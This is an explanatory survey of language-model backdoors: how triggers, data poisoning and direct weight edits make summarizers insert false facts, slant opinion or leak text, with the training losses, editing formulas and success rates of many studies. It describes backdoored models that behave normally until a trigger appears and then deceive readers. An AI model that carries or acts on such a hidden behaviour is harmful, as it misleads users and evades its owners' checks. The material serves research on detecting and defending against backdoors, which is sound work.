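# Language-model backdoors that falsify summaries, shift sentiment or leak private text

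## What is a language-model backdoor, and why is it different when the output is free text?

A language-model backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained or edited into a language model and that appears only when the input meets a certain condition, called the trigger. On all other input, the model works as its users expect. Researchers first studied backdoors in programs that sort images, and later texts, into categories. Language models write summaries, answer questions and operate other software, so an attacker can cause more than a wrong category. The output might contain a false statement, favour an opinion the attacker chose, or disclose private text.

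Developers build such a model in stages. In pre-training, it learns general patterns of language from an enormous collection of unlabelled text, much of it scraped from the web. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specific dataset. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on pairs of requests and good responses, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. In deployment, the assistant's operator usually puts a system prompt before the user's messages. This prompt gives standing instructions on task and manner, and users normally do not see it.

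Every training stage uses data, and much of it comes from people the developers don't know. An attacker can poison this data by adding their own examples. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which concludes a research programme on backdoors, lists pre-training, instruction tuning and training on human feedback among the stages where this can happen. An attacker who has the finished model can also directly change its parameters, the numbers set during training.

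### Two goals in one model

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example. A small model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question and the answer agrees with the user's suggestion. After training, a user who asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito gets the answer Lima, but gets Quito if the phrase comes before the question. Accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%, and nothing in the model's ordinary answers reveals the phrase. A tester would have to guess it from a vocabulary of about fifty thousand tokens (words and pieces of words), and a trigger may be several tokens long.

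The example shows the attacker's two goals, which are normal output on clean inputs and chosen output on triggered ones. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) write these goals as two conditions in *MetaBackdoor*. Let f be the backdoored model, x an input, y the correct output for x, z the output the attacker wants, and T(x, t) the input x with the trigger t applied.

f(x) ≈ y, for clean inputs

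f(T(x, t)) = z, for triggered inputs

Without the clean condition, the attack would be of little use, because the owner would notice that the model was broken and discard it. Training on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples serves both goals. In *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of such attacks, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) define the training loss as the error on the clean examples plus λ times the error on the poisoned ones, where the weight λ sets the balance between stealth and effect. An attacker who only supplies data cannot set λ and can influence this balance only through the number and content of the examples.

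### Kinds of trigger

A trigger can be a rare string such as "Quartz ledger:", which hardly anyone would type by accident. It can also be an ordinary name or topic. A model might classify film reviews correctly but label every review that mentions James Bond as positive. A trigger can also be the length of the text, which requires no particular words. Wen and colleagues trained a news classifier that sorted short articles correctly but assigned any article of 90 tokens or more to the category "World". With a length trigger, T has nothing to insert, and the condition for triggered inputs covers every text that is long enough. The attacker can also specify a range of lengths or one exact length.

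*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) recounts that earlier research first used inserted words as triggers, then added two stealthier kinds, sentence style and grammatical structure. Terminology varies, and *Lethe* (2025) calls attacks that depend on topic or syntax "triggerless" because no fixed string appears in the input, although the topic or syntax still activates the backdoor as a string would. Some attacks combine triggers, and the model misbehaves only when all of them occur together.

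The choice of trigger determines who will set off the backdoor. Under the glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's terminology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a trigger must be rare in normal operation, or users will grow suspicious. A politician's name is too common to meet that requirement, but it can still serve as a trigger if the resulting text arouses no suspicion, which is possible when the output is free text.

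### The basic rates

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. It was easy to count at first. The early study *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019) tested each trigger sentence on 300 test reviews and counted how many the model switched from negative to positive.

A backdoor's effect is measured by comparison with a clean model, trained without the backdoor. Wen and colleagues' clean news classifier put 25% of the test inputs into the target category, as expected with four categories. Their backdoored version put 96.9% there with an exact-length trigger, so the backdoor accounts for about 72 percentage points of that rate.

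False activation rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the backdoor fires anyway. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MEGen*, call it the false triggered rate and compute it by scoring clean inputs as if they were triggered. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) reports an "accidental trigger rate", but that figure is the average toxicity probability a classifier assigns to the outputs. It does not count activations, so it is not comparable with false activation rates. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, add a harder test using strings that resemble the trigger without matching it, on which a precise backdoor does not fire either.

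Poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, so 520 poisoned examples in a set of 52,000 is a rate of 1%. It is a natural measure for a small fine-tuning set but can mislead for a large one, since Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor both a small model and one more than twenty times larger.

### From a wrong label to a plausible text

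A classifier has one right answer for each input. If a backdoor makes it label a negative review "positive", anyone who reads the review can see the error. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) applied this kind of attack to instruction-following models. Its results, now historical, show where the old approach stopped working well.

They used Tk-Instruct, a family of instruction-tuned models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. In one experiment, they tried to make the models treat "James Bond" as a sign of positive sentiment by adding poisoned examples to five of the ten training datasets. They then tested the models on negative texts that mentioned the name, taken from thirteen classification tasks absent from training. The backdoor spread to these tasks, and the 3-billion and 11-billion models mislabelled nearly all the texts when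 the number of poisoned examples was high. With 100 poisoned examples, the rate was 92.8%. It was still 55.6% when all 100 had correct labels, which would have left a human checker nothing to correct.

In a broader experiment, Wan and colleagues targeted any task, including ones where the model composes text. The triggered outputs averaged two characters, against 27 for a clean model. On question rewriting, the score fell by almost 70 points on ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE, which rates a text by the words and phrases it shares with a reference. Without the trigger, the poisoned model did slightly better than the clean one, 47.4 against 46.2. The attack therefore met the goal of normal behaviour and caused harm, but the harm was crude, because a user who asks for a translation and receives two characters knows that something has failed. Vassilev and colleagues cite the study for models that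 "incorrectly summarize" as well as for degenerate outputs, but its evidence is strong only for degenerate outputs.

The study found mixed evidence that larger models are easier to poison, although it is also remembered for warning that they are. In the sentiment experiment, poisoning succeeded more than twice as often on the 3-billion-parameter model as on the 770-million one. In the broader experiment, however, the largest model lost an average of 25.0 points and the smallest lost 36.9. In later pre-training runs by Souly and colleagues, on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the same number of poisoned documents worked about equally well at every size.

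What free text offers an attacker is room. Ten people who summarise the same article will write ten different summaries, and many of them will be acceptable. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, had already built an attack on this observation, two years before Wan and colleagues. The attacker in their scheme does not fix the output z in advance. A yes-or-no check m stands in its place, for instance "is this summary positive about the company?", and the condition for triggered inputs becomes:

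m(f(T(x, t))) = 1, while f(T(x, t)) remains an acceptable output for its input

When each input has only one correct label, a model cannot give the correct label and also a different one that the attacker wants. When many texts are acceptable, the model can meet both requirements by choosing an acceptable text that also serves the attacker. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the result model spinning. An attacker who wants to change a fact instead of the tone has the same freedom, except that a false summary is acceptable only to a reader who does not compare it with the article.

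Free-text output makes the owner's usual checks less reliable. An owner who monitors ROUGE scores may notice almost nothing, because ROUGE measures overlap in wording, not truth. Attacks are also harder to score. Qiu and colleagues backdoored models to complete a task while inserting prepared content. To score the attack, they searched the outputs for keywords, passed the remainder to GPT-4, and then read whatever was left by hand.

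Backdoors steer free text less predictably than they change labels. Li and colleagues ran five poisoning attacks on four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and modify) from 2023 and 2024. When the aim was a wrong sentiment label, success averaged between 96% and 99%, depending on the model. When the aim was to tilt the sentiment of an open-ended answer, individual results ranged from 5% to 92%. Part of this gap comes from different baselines. Clean models already gave the target label about half the time but produced the tilted answers in under 3% of cases, and the average rise over the clean model was similar for both aims. The baselines don't explain why the steering results varied so widely, though. Li and colleagues suspect that one attack succeeded only 5% to 13% of the time at steering because a numeral makes a poor trigger. But the same attack reached 91%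 or more on labels with the same four models, so they had clearly learned to detect the numeral. They seem instead to have learned the open-ended behaviour badly.

### Who takes part

Wen and colleagues complain that earlier work often didn't make clear who exploits a backdoor, or how. Four parties matter to that question. A data supplier contributes training examples, perhaps as an annotation contractor or the publisher of a free dataset, and has no control after that. A model distributor publishes a finished model on a site such as Hugging Face, the main public repository, and may have changed any of its parameters. The model owner trains or downloads a model and puts it into service, and the user talks to it.

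The attacker is most often the model's supplier or distributor, and the victim is an owner who deploys the model in good faith. Owners can also be attackers. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, point out that a company that wants to sway opinion might prefer a backdoor to an instruction in its system prompt, because prompts leak and auditors read logs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe another case, in which nobody is deceived about the model. The attacker runs it privately and posts the slanted summaries on social media, where the victims are readers who never used the model.

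The user of a backdoored model can be a victim of the attack or a participant in it. A colluding user is the attacker or someone working with the attacker, and enters the trigger on purpose. Stealing a system prompt normally requires a colluding user, because the model prints the stolen text in its reply and someone has to read it there. The same is true of extracting the data an owner used to fine-tune a downloaded model. A rare string works well as the trigger for these thefts, since honest users are unlikely to enter it by accident.

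False facts and slanted opinions can mislead a user who doesn't know about the backdoor. The attacker doesn't have to be present or see the output, but the trigger has to appear in ordinary use, so names and topics are likely triggers. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by who enters the trigger. If the attacker enters it, the paper counts the model's provider as the victim, because the attack can damage its reputation or make an agent take harmful actions. If users enter it unknowingly, the paper counts them as the victims.

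Leaking a user's conversation to an outsider also requires an outbound channel, because the victim, not the attacker, reads the reply. A tool call, which is structured output that requests an action from other software, such as sending an email, can provide one. Wen and colleagues demonstrate this as a proof of concept with a length trigger, which a conversation can set off just by continuing. If the application has no such channel, or a person must approve each action, the disclosure may get no further than the user's own screen.

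### Prompt injection and ordinary bias

Prompt injection can produce the same symptoms in a model that has no backdoor. It exploits the way applications combine untrusted text with instructions from a more trusted party in a single input. The user may type the hostile instruction (direct prompt injection), or the application may fetch a web page or document that contains it (indirect prompt injection). Because the attack is written out in the input, replacing the model with a clean one may change nothing. A backdoor, by contrast, is in the model's parameters. Its trigger need not be an instruction (it can be a name such as "James Bond"), and a clean model given the same input behaves normally.

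An attacker who plants a trigger in a web page for a backdoored model to read would be a borderline case, because the attacker also controls part of the input. The name "virtual prompt injection" can also be confusing, because Yan and colleagues use it for a backdoor that makes a model answer as if an unseen instruction had been added to the request. They stress that nobody has to tamper with the input while the model is in use.

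Ordinary bias has no trigger, and models absorb it from their training text without any attacker. Yan and colleagues' clean model, Alpaca 7B, gave negative answers to none of the test questions about Joe Biden, 6% of those about OpenAI and 10% of those about abortion. Someone could also openly slant a model by fine-tuning it on a partisan corpus, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov observe that this requires a large body of text that already expresses the view, and none exists for a new product or an unknown candidate.

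When the trigger is a rare string, a backdoor is easy to test for by comparing the model's outputs with and without the string. When the trigger is a topic, the test is less clear, because a model that is harsh about one company may have a backdoor or may have been trained on a lot of bad press. Yan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "backdoor" is a loose term for their own topic-triggered attack, which is strictly targeted poisoning. To isolate the attack's effect, they compare the model with a clean one and also ask the same kinds of question about related topics. An outsider who has only the suspect model can compare its answers across topics, but can't compare them with a clean model's.

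## How can a backdoor put false facts into a summary?

A backdoor can make a summary false in several ways, some much harder for a model to learn than others. Suppose an invented news item says the town of Harwick will close its river bridge for 14 weeks from March while the contractor Tarrow & Sons replaces corroded cables, and an attacker has made the contractor's name the trigger.

| Outcome | Summary |
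|---|---|
| Clean model | Harwick's bridge will close for 14 weeks from March while Tarrow & Sons replaces corroded cables. |
| Fixed phrase inserted | Harwick's bridge will close for 14 weeks from March while Tarrow & Sons replaces corroded cables. Brightway has the best loans. |
| Detail replaced | Harwick's bridge will close for 4 weeks from March while Tarrow & Sons replaces corroded cables. |
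| False claim asserted | Harwick's bridge will close for 14 weeks from March because Tarrow & Sons installed faulty cables. |

The fixed phrase is the easiest to learn because the model would add the same sentence whatever the article was about, even to a football report that mentioned Tarrow & Sons. To replace a detail, the model has to find the duration in this article, choose a wrong but believable one, and get everything else right. If y is the correct summary, the attacker wants the model to write z = g(y), where g changes one detail, so z is different for every article.

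A backdoored model may repeat one prepared false claim about the contractor, or it may invent an accusation that suits the article. The difference matters when interpreting the experiments, because a model that repeats a prepared claim is only inserting a fixed phrase.

### Fixed words and unrelated text

In *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models*, Chen, Cheng and Huang (2023) tested models that turn one text into another. For summaries, they fine-tuned two sizes of BART, a 2019 model, on about 287,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Their trigger was a surname, planted by what they call name substitution. They picked articles that mentioned a person who was also named in the summary, replaced that person's name in the article with the trigger surname, and put a slur in the corresponding place in the summary.

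Poisoning 0.2% of the training articles, about 570, put the slur in 90.3% of the larger model's triggered summaries and 90.1% of the smaller one's. With a tenth as many poisoned articles, both rates were still around 61%. On clean articles, the larger model's score on ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, fell only from 42.95 to 42.82. Chen and colleagues also tested the attack on 1,000 tweets in which the surname occurred naturally, and it succeeded 83.1% and 80.7% of the time.

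The term "name substitution" describes how the trigger got into the training articles, not a model that swaps one person for another. The output is the same slur every time, and the attack counts as a success wherever the slur appears. The experiment partly resembles replacing a detail, since the poisoned summaries had the slur where a name belonged. But it doesn't show whether the model learned to put the slur there, or whether the other facts stayed correct.

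Whole sentences were harder to plant. In the translation tests, the model at first rarely produced the political slogan that Chen and colleagues had chosen. When the input was very short, it instead produced a sentence saying that a vote would take place at noon the next day. After Chen and colleagues redesigned the poisoned examples, the slogan appeared in 99.5% of translations when the surname came first in the input, but in only 46.0% when the surname was placed at random.

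Chen and colleagues also trained BART to leave things out by stopping when it reached the trigger surname. Summaries normally averaged about 55 words. The average fell to 12 when the surname was the second word of the article, but only to 43 when it was the first. An omission can mislead as badly as a false statement, but a summary that stops mid-sentence looks broken.

Two studies by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and IBM compared summarization with text completion, in which a model continues a passage. In *Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones*, Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues (2023) used T5-small to summarize US bills and news, and GPT-2 to continue Wikipedia articles and office emails. The attack was meant to make both models write an unrelated passage of medical text when the input contained a trigger. To score it, the researchers chose twelve medical terms from that passage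 and calculated the average share that appeared in the output.

Jiang and colleagues found that poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to backdoor a summarization model, provided they fine-tuned the whole model and put the trigger at the start of the input. Text completion needed at least 5%, even though the triggers were longer relative to the input. The researchers concluded that summarization is easier to attack.

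That conclusion is shaky because the two tasks used different models and probably datasets of very different sizes. If the datasets were the sizes the same group reported a year later, 1% of the two summarization sets was about 190 and 570 examples, and 5% of the two completion sets was about 470 and 290. The number of poisoned examples would then have been similar in both tasks, despite the different rates. Souly and colleagues later found that in pre-training, the number matters more than the rate, and the same may be true here.

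The follow-up paper, *Turning Generative Models Degenerate* (Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues, 2024), examined prefix-tuning, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. With 5% of the bills poisoned, the share of medical terms in triggered summaries rose from about 20% with the smallest set of added parameters to nearly 100% with sets more than twice as large.

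The choice of trigger also mattered. A single rare string, the standard trigger in attacks on classifiers, had almost no effect on the bill summaries, but a trigger made of full sentences worked. Jiang and colleagues had expected this because a short string makes up very little of a long document. However, Chen and colleagues used an equally short trigger, a surname, and it worked in news articles with far less poisoned data. This may be because they fine-tuned all of BART's parameters.

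According to the 2024 study, an attacker might want to change a generated text's meaning (for example, by turning every number into zero), insert harmful content, or replace the text with something irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues tested only irrelevant text. Someone who asks for a summary of a housing bill and gets a paragraph about kidney failure will not form a false belief about the bill. Both studies therefore give good evidence that an attacker can control a summary, but only weak evidence that the attacker can use it to deceive.

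All of these results are historical. T5-small has about 60 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the models in the experiments that follow.

### Editing the model instead of its data

Qiu and colleagues directly changed the parameters of an already trained model instead of poisoning its training data. Their method, MEGen, adapts a technique for correcting individual facts in a model. The technique treats certain layers as a lookup table, where a key that encodes the words so far retrieves a value that influences the next words. If W is the layer's matrix of parameters, K₀ the existing keys and V₀ their values, then WK₀ = V₀.

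The attacker wants new keys K₁, which encode the trigger in the context of a task, to retrieve new values V₁, which lead to the attacker's content. The edit adds this matrix to W:

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁

R is the difference between the values the attacker wants and those the layer currently returns. The rest of the formula comes from minimising the squared error over the old and new pairs together, so the edit adds the new association while changing the old ones as little as possible.

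Qiu and colleagues edited a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters, using 5 to 30 examples for each task. For news summaries, the edit took 52 to 204 seconds. The attack success rate was 91.6% to 98.0%, and the false activation rate was 0.6% to 1.4%. More examples didn't reliably raise the success rate, which was lowest with 30. On clean articles, ROUGE-1 fell from 28.0 to about 27 or 27.6.

Some of the edited model's outputs contained the prepared content in full, others kept only part of its sentence structure, and a few replaced the prepared content with dangerous material the model generated itself. Asked to summarize a story about a former baseball pitcher, the model began with his recent news, then called him a dangerous individual who should be arrested and charged with a crime.

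That output resembles the accusation against the Harwick contractor because it is directed at whoever the article is about. It is the most worrying result in the paper and the hardest to quantify, because the success rate counts any output with the injected kind of content. A clumsy digression about terrorism therefore counts as much as a believable accusation, and Qiu and colleagues do not report how often the model produced each.

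### A false claim asserted with confidence

The most detailed test of a planted false claim uses questions instead of articles. *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker's work to an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task in several steps. The agent proposes a natural-sounding trigger, writes poisoned pairs of requests and answers, and checks whether each pair reads naturally. It revises weak pairs up to three times or discards them, then starts the fine-tuning. One complete attack with 100 poisoned examples took about 21 minutes and cost roughly 30 cents.

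The false claim was that McDonald's is a famous AI company. On triggered questions, for instance about leading institutions in AI, the model was supposed to state this as a fact. Li and colleagues mixed 1,000 ordinary training examples with 10, 50, 100 or 200 poisoned ones. They calculate the poisoning rate against the ordinary examples, so 100 poisoned examples count as 10%. These are the attack success rates:

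| Model | 10 (1%) | 50 (5%) | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.49% | 90.20% | 95.33% | 98.33% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.78% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.11% | 23.33% | 43.73% | 63.14% |

With 100 poisoned examples, the same attack worked every time on Mistral but less than half the time on Qwen2.5. Most of the success rates that Li and colleagues report for this task are multiples of 1/51, which suggests that the test had about fifty questions. A gap of 56 points is far too large to be due to chance in a test of that size.

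Qwen2.5 can learn to produce the false claim. When Li and colleagues used an older kind of trigger, a fixed string at the start of the request, 100 poisoned examples led the model to produce the claim 88.24% of the time. It can also learn natural-sounding triggers, since the agent's method reached 82.46% on it in a separate test with biased recommendations. Conspicuous triggers did not always work well on Qwen2.5, though. When the fixed string was at a random position in the request, the success rate was only 52.94%, compared with more than 96% on the other two models.

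Li and colleagues do not explain the gap. Most likely, Qwen2.5 needs more examples than the other two models to connect most triggers with this claim under the same training settings. Its success rate was still climbing at 200 examples. A company that chose Qwen2.5 for its apparent resistance would be protected only until an attacker added more data or put a fixed string at the start of the request.

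According to the paper's text, the agent's method also beat two older attacks on Qwen2.5, one with several triggers and one based on virtual prompt injection. But the paper's results put it slightly behind both, at 43.73% against 48.67% and 46.86%. In a test of fifty questions, this is a difference of two or three answers, so the three methods performed about equally well. The agent mainly adds convenience, along with poisoned requests that look less suspicious.

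Li and colleagues also tried the method on more dangerous falsehoods. For medical misinformation, they report a success rate of 86.5% with 100 poisoned examples and 98.2% with 200, but they give much less detail about that test.

These rates may not apply to summaries, for two reasons. The claim about McDonald's never changes, so the model only has to memorise it. The questions are also short. When Li and colleagues had a larger Qwen2.5 model review entire research papers, success reached only 56%, even with a poisoning rate of 50%. They suspect that the trigger has less influence in a long input. Length can't be the only cause, because Chen and colleagues passed 90% on full news articles, although their model had to produce only one word.

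### Details that change with the article

Subtle substitution is the most dangerous of the three outcomes because nothing in the summary looks odd. The backdoor might change 14 weeks to 4 weeks in one article and a £2 million fine to £5 million in the next. Published tests of this on news are hard to find, even among work from 2025 and 2026, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for fixed insertions.

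One attack on a translation model came close to putting false facts into a summary. Chen and colleagues describe a 2021 attack by Wallace and colleagues that made a German-to-English model translate "iced coffee" as "hot coffee" and "beef burger" as "fish burger". The errors are believable and the rest of each sentence is normal, but each error is a single swap prepared in advance. Chen and colleagues also note that the attack required a trigger and a replacement with similar meanings.

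On nearly every question containing the trigger, Khilar's model agreed with whatever capital city the user suggested. Its wrong answers therefore vary with the question, but the model only has to repeat the one the user supplied.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) comes closest to describing a backdoor that puts false facts into a summary. A chat template is a small piece of code, distributed with a model, that arranges the system prompt and messages into the format the model expects. The attack changes this code so that, whenever the user's request contains a certain phrase, it adds a hidden instruction to give plausible but incorrect answers. The Llama models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 89.4% to 9.2%.

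The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth. One model said that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest. The attack leaves the model's parameters untouched, and a clean template would restore the correct answers, so it isn't strictly a backdoor in the model. But it shows that ordinary models can invent a suitable falsehood for each question when told to.

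An attacker could try to train the same instruction into a model by virtual prompt injection. It is an open question whether the model would then follow it reliably on long articles without spoiling the rest of the summary.

One reason so few people have tried this may be that success is hard to measure. An experimenter can search thousands of summaries for a slur, or for the claim that McDonald's is an AI company. Jiang and colleagues' method of counting target terms would also detect a backdoor that turned every number into zero. But it would miss one that gave each article a different wrong number, because there is no fixed term to search for. ROUGE would miss it too, because it compares only wording.

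### A faithful summary that costs more

A backdoor can also do harm without making the summary false. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, trained models to write a long summary when the user had asked for a brief one. They used four open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 600 million to 12 billion parameters. Their training data paired each document with a short summary and a long one. In 2% of the examples that asked for brevity, they added a trigger and swapped in the long summary.

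They measured the effect as an inflation rate:

inflation rate = 100% × (average length with the trigger) / (average length without it)

Both lengths come from the same model and the same request for brevity, so a rate of 100% means the trigger has no effect. Triggered outputs were between 6.2 and 7.3 times as long as untriggered ones on summaries of civil rights lawsuits, and between 1.6 and 2.3 times as long on news. In clean models, the trigger phrase changed the length by less than 7%. Much of the difference between lawsuits and news comes from the training data, where the long summaries were about five times the length of the short ones for lawsuits and three times for news.

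The added text was accurate. Li and colleagues had a language model rate each summary's consistency with its source on a scale from 1 to 5. For lawsuits, the smallest model's triggered summaries scored 4.36, compared with 4.34 for the long summaries it wrote on request. In all four models, triggered summaries scored at least slightly higher than the brief ones.

The harm is therefore a higher bill. Some providers charge five times as much for each token a model writes as for each token it reads. A lawsuit in this dataset runs to about 1,100 tokens and its short summary to about 30. At those prices, lengthening the summary to 200 tokens raises the total cost of the request by about two thirds. For a news article of average length, doubling the summary adds about a quarter to the cost. This would matter to a company that summarizes millions of documents, but someone who reads one summary might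 not mind.

Honest users can easily set off this backdoor. In one version, Li and colleagues used the word "briefly" as the trigger, while the ordinary training requests said "tersely". The effect spread to other words with the same meaning. Some of those words also lengthened the clean model's summaries, but by much less.

The result also bears on subtle substitution, because the long summary is different for every document. The attack worked on lawsuits with only about two dozen poisoned examples, so a model doesn't need thousands to learn a triggered behaviour that depends on the input text. However, the ordinary training examples had already taught these models to write long summaries on request. The trigger only had to select that skill, whereas no normal summarization dataset teaches a model to get one number wrong.

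### False facts without a trigger

Poisoning can also make a model unreliable for everyone. Thota and Nilizadeh (2024), in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, inverted the sentiment of training summaries so that good news became bad and bad news good. There was no trigger, and hence no backdoor. They chose which summaries to invert with influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example had more or less weight. For an example z, the estimated effect on the parameters is proportional to:

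−H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) describes how the model's error on example z changes as its parameters change, and H describes how sharply the total error curves around the trained parameters. An attacker gains most by poisoning the examples with the largest effect. Because H is enormous for a language model, Thota and Nilizadeh used an approximation that needs less computation.

Thota and Nilizadeh fine-tuned BART, T5 and Pegasus on 2,000 examples and inverted between 2.5% and 50% of the training summaries. At 5% the models changed only slightly, and at 30% all three were badly skewed. The poisoned examples also worked on models other than the one used to select them. When T5 was trained on news examples chosen with BART, it inverted 23% of its summaries at a poisoning rate of 10%, and 80% at a rate of 20%. These poisoning rates are much higher than Chen and colleagues' 0.2%, but the dataset was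 so small that 20% of it was only 400 examples, fewer than Chen and colleagues used.

Inverting the tone of a summary can also change its facts. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a model trained on news summaries, 10% of which had their tone inverted. Its summary of a deadly earthquake reported positive developments and described the victims as enjoying a camping trip. Anyone who read a few of the model's summaries would notice an error like this, but a trigger keeps such errors hidden by limiting them to inputs that contain it.

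A false fact planted in a model can escape notice even without a trigger if it is narrow enough. In 2023, the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this with PoisonGPT. It edited one fact in the open-weight model GPT-J-6B so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under a name that resembled the original developer's. Anyone who asked who was first on the Moon would get the false answer, but someone running general tests had little reason to ask. Jiang and colleagues cite PoisonGPT as proof that such attacks are practical.

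Alber and colleagues found that tests can miss a similar problem in medicine, in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. When they replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation, the model became more likely to give harmful medical answers but still did as well as a clean model on standard medical benchmarks. Better questions would have exposed the problem in both cases, because the models gave false answers without a trigger. A backdoored model answers even those questions correctly unless the trigger is present.

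## How does a backdoor tilt the opinion a text expresses?

A text can mislead without making a false statement. A summary of a company's annual results can open with record sales or with a lawsuit, and can call the same plan ambitious or risky. Slant is harder to catch than a wrong number because a reader who checks each statement against the source will find no errors. It is also harder to train into a model. No single word or sentence makes a summary favourable, so the attacker has no fixed output for the model to copy.

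Model spinning scores the model's text during training and adjusts the model to raise the score. Virtual prompt injection instead trains the model on slanted answers written by another language model.

### Training a model against a score

In 2021, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wanted to build a model that writes slanted summaries, but they had no examples to train it on for a new politician or product. Classifiers already existed that could detect whether a text was positive, toxic or supportive of a claim, so the researchers attached one to the output of a summarization model and used its classifications as a training signal.

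This raised a technical problem. At each position in a summary, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, and the software then picks one word. Training traces an error back through the calculation to find out which parameters to change. The trace stops at the pick, because a small change in the probabilities usually leads to the same word. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore skipped the pick and gave the classifier "pseudo-words", which are mixtures of all the words weighted by their probabilities:

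pseudo-word = σ(θ(x)) × W

Here θ(x) is the model's raw score for each word, σ converts the scores into probabilities, and W contains the vector (list of numbers) that represents each word inside the classifier. If the model gives "gamble" a probability of 60% and "investment" 40%, the classifier receives 0.6 times the vector for "gamble" plus 0.4 times the vector for "investment". If the attacker wants a positive text, the trace shows that a larger share of "investment" would make the classifier judge the text more positive, so training raises that word's probability. Both words already suited the context, so the summary can stay plausible.

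The complete training loss has four parts:

ℓ = α·L_main(x, y) + (1 − α)·L_spin(x\*, z) + (1/c)·[α·L_main(x\*, ỹ) + (1 − α)·L_spin(x, z̄)]

L_main is the model's error as a summarizer, and L_spin is the gap between the classifier's output and the label the attacker wants. The article is x and its reference summary is y; adding the trigger to them gives x\* and ỹ. The attacker's label is z, for example "positive", and z̄ is its opposite. The weight α balances accuracy against slant, and c reduces the influence of the last two terms.

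| Part of the loss | What it protects |
|---|---|
| L_main(x, y) | The accuracy of ordinary summaries |
| L_spin(x\*, z) | The slant when the trigger is present |
| L_main(x\*, ỹ) | The link between a triggered summary and its article |
| L_spin(x, z̄) | Ordinary summaries, by pushing them away from the slant |

When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov left out the last two parts, nearly 100% of the triggered summaries counted as positive, but their ROUGE-1 score fell from about 40 to below 2, so the model had stopped summarizing. Ordinary summaries stayed as positive as before, which suggests that the fourth part was not essential here. It could also distort ordinary summaries, since the share that were positive fell from 41% to as little as 21% when the last two parts had full weight. Setting c to 4 avoided both problems on BBC news.

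If the trigger name appeared in the training articles but never in their summaries, the model would learn to leave it out, while an attacker promoting a politician needs the summary to include the name. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore looked for a name that occurred in both the article and its summary, and replaced it with the trigger in both places.

### What happened to the news summaries

The main experiment used BART-base, a model with 140 million parameters, and XSum, a collection of BBC articles with very short summaries. About 204,000 articles served for training and 11,332 for testing. These are the shares of summaries that received the attacker's label:

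| Attacker's label | Clean model | Spun model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 41.2% | 65.3% |
| Negative | 58.8% | 73.6% |
| Toxic | 31.3% | 48.9% |
| Insulting | 8.0% | 21.4% |
| Supports "success" | 14.6% | 43.4% |
| Supports "disaster" | 9.3% | 47.6% |

For positive spin, ROUGE-1 fell from 41.7 to 40.2 with the trigger and rose to 41.9 without it. For 1,000 articles that mention the trigger, the clean model would write 412 positive summaries and the spun model 653, leaving 347 negative. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give two reasons for the remaining negative summaries: the trigger may occur at an unhelpful place in the article, and some news is too grim for a summary that is both coherent and positive.

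One test article described the heaps of mining waste around the Scottish town of Livingston. The clean model wrote that Livingston was a small town and home to some of the country's last mining communities. The spun model wrote of "a strong sense of optimism about the future" and placed the scene on the River Clyde, which does not flow through Livingston's county. The spun model still had a higher ROUGE-1 score than the clean model, 37.3 against 32.1.

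The percentages in the table need some caution because the same classifier was used to train and score each spun model. A model can learn to score well on one classifier without becoming more persuasive to people. The sentiment classifier was trained on Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, and the positively spun summary of a story about an escaped lion called the animal "badass". When GPT-2 continued news articles in a separate test, the share of positive texts rose from 48.3% to 94.4%, but the published samples use "fantastic" in almost every other sentence. The toxicity classifier also labelled nearly a third of the clean BBC summaries as toxic, so its scores can show that spinning changed the text, but not how offensive the text became.

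Results on other kinds of text varied widely. The share of positive summaries rose by 23.5 points on short chat dialogues and by 11.6 on CNN and Daily Mail articles. On Newsroom, which collects articles from 38 publishers, it rose by only 2.5 points, and the summaries got worse, with ROUGE-1 falling by 3.7.

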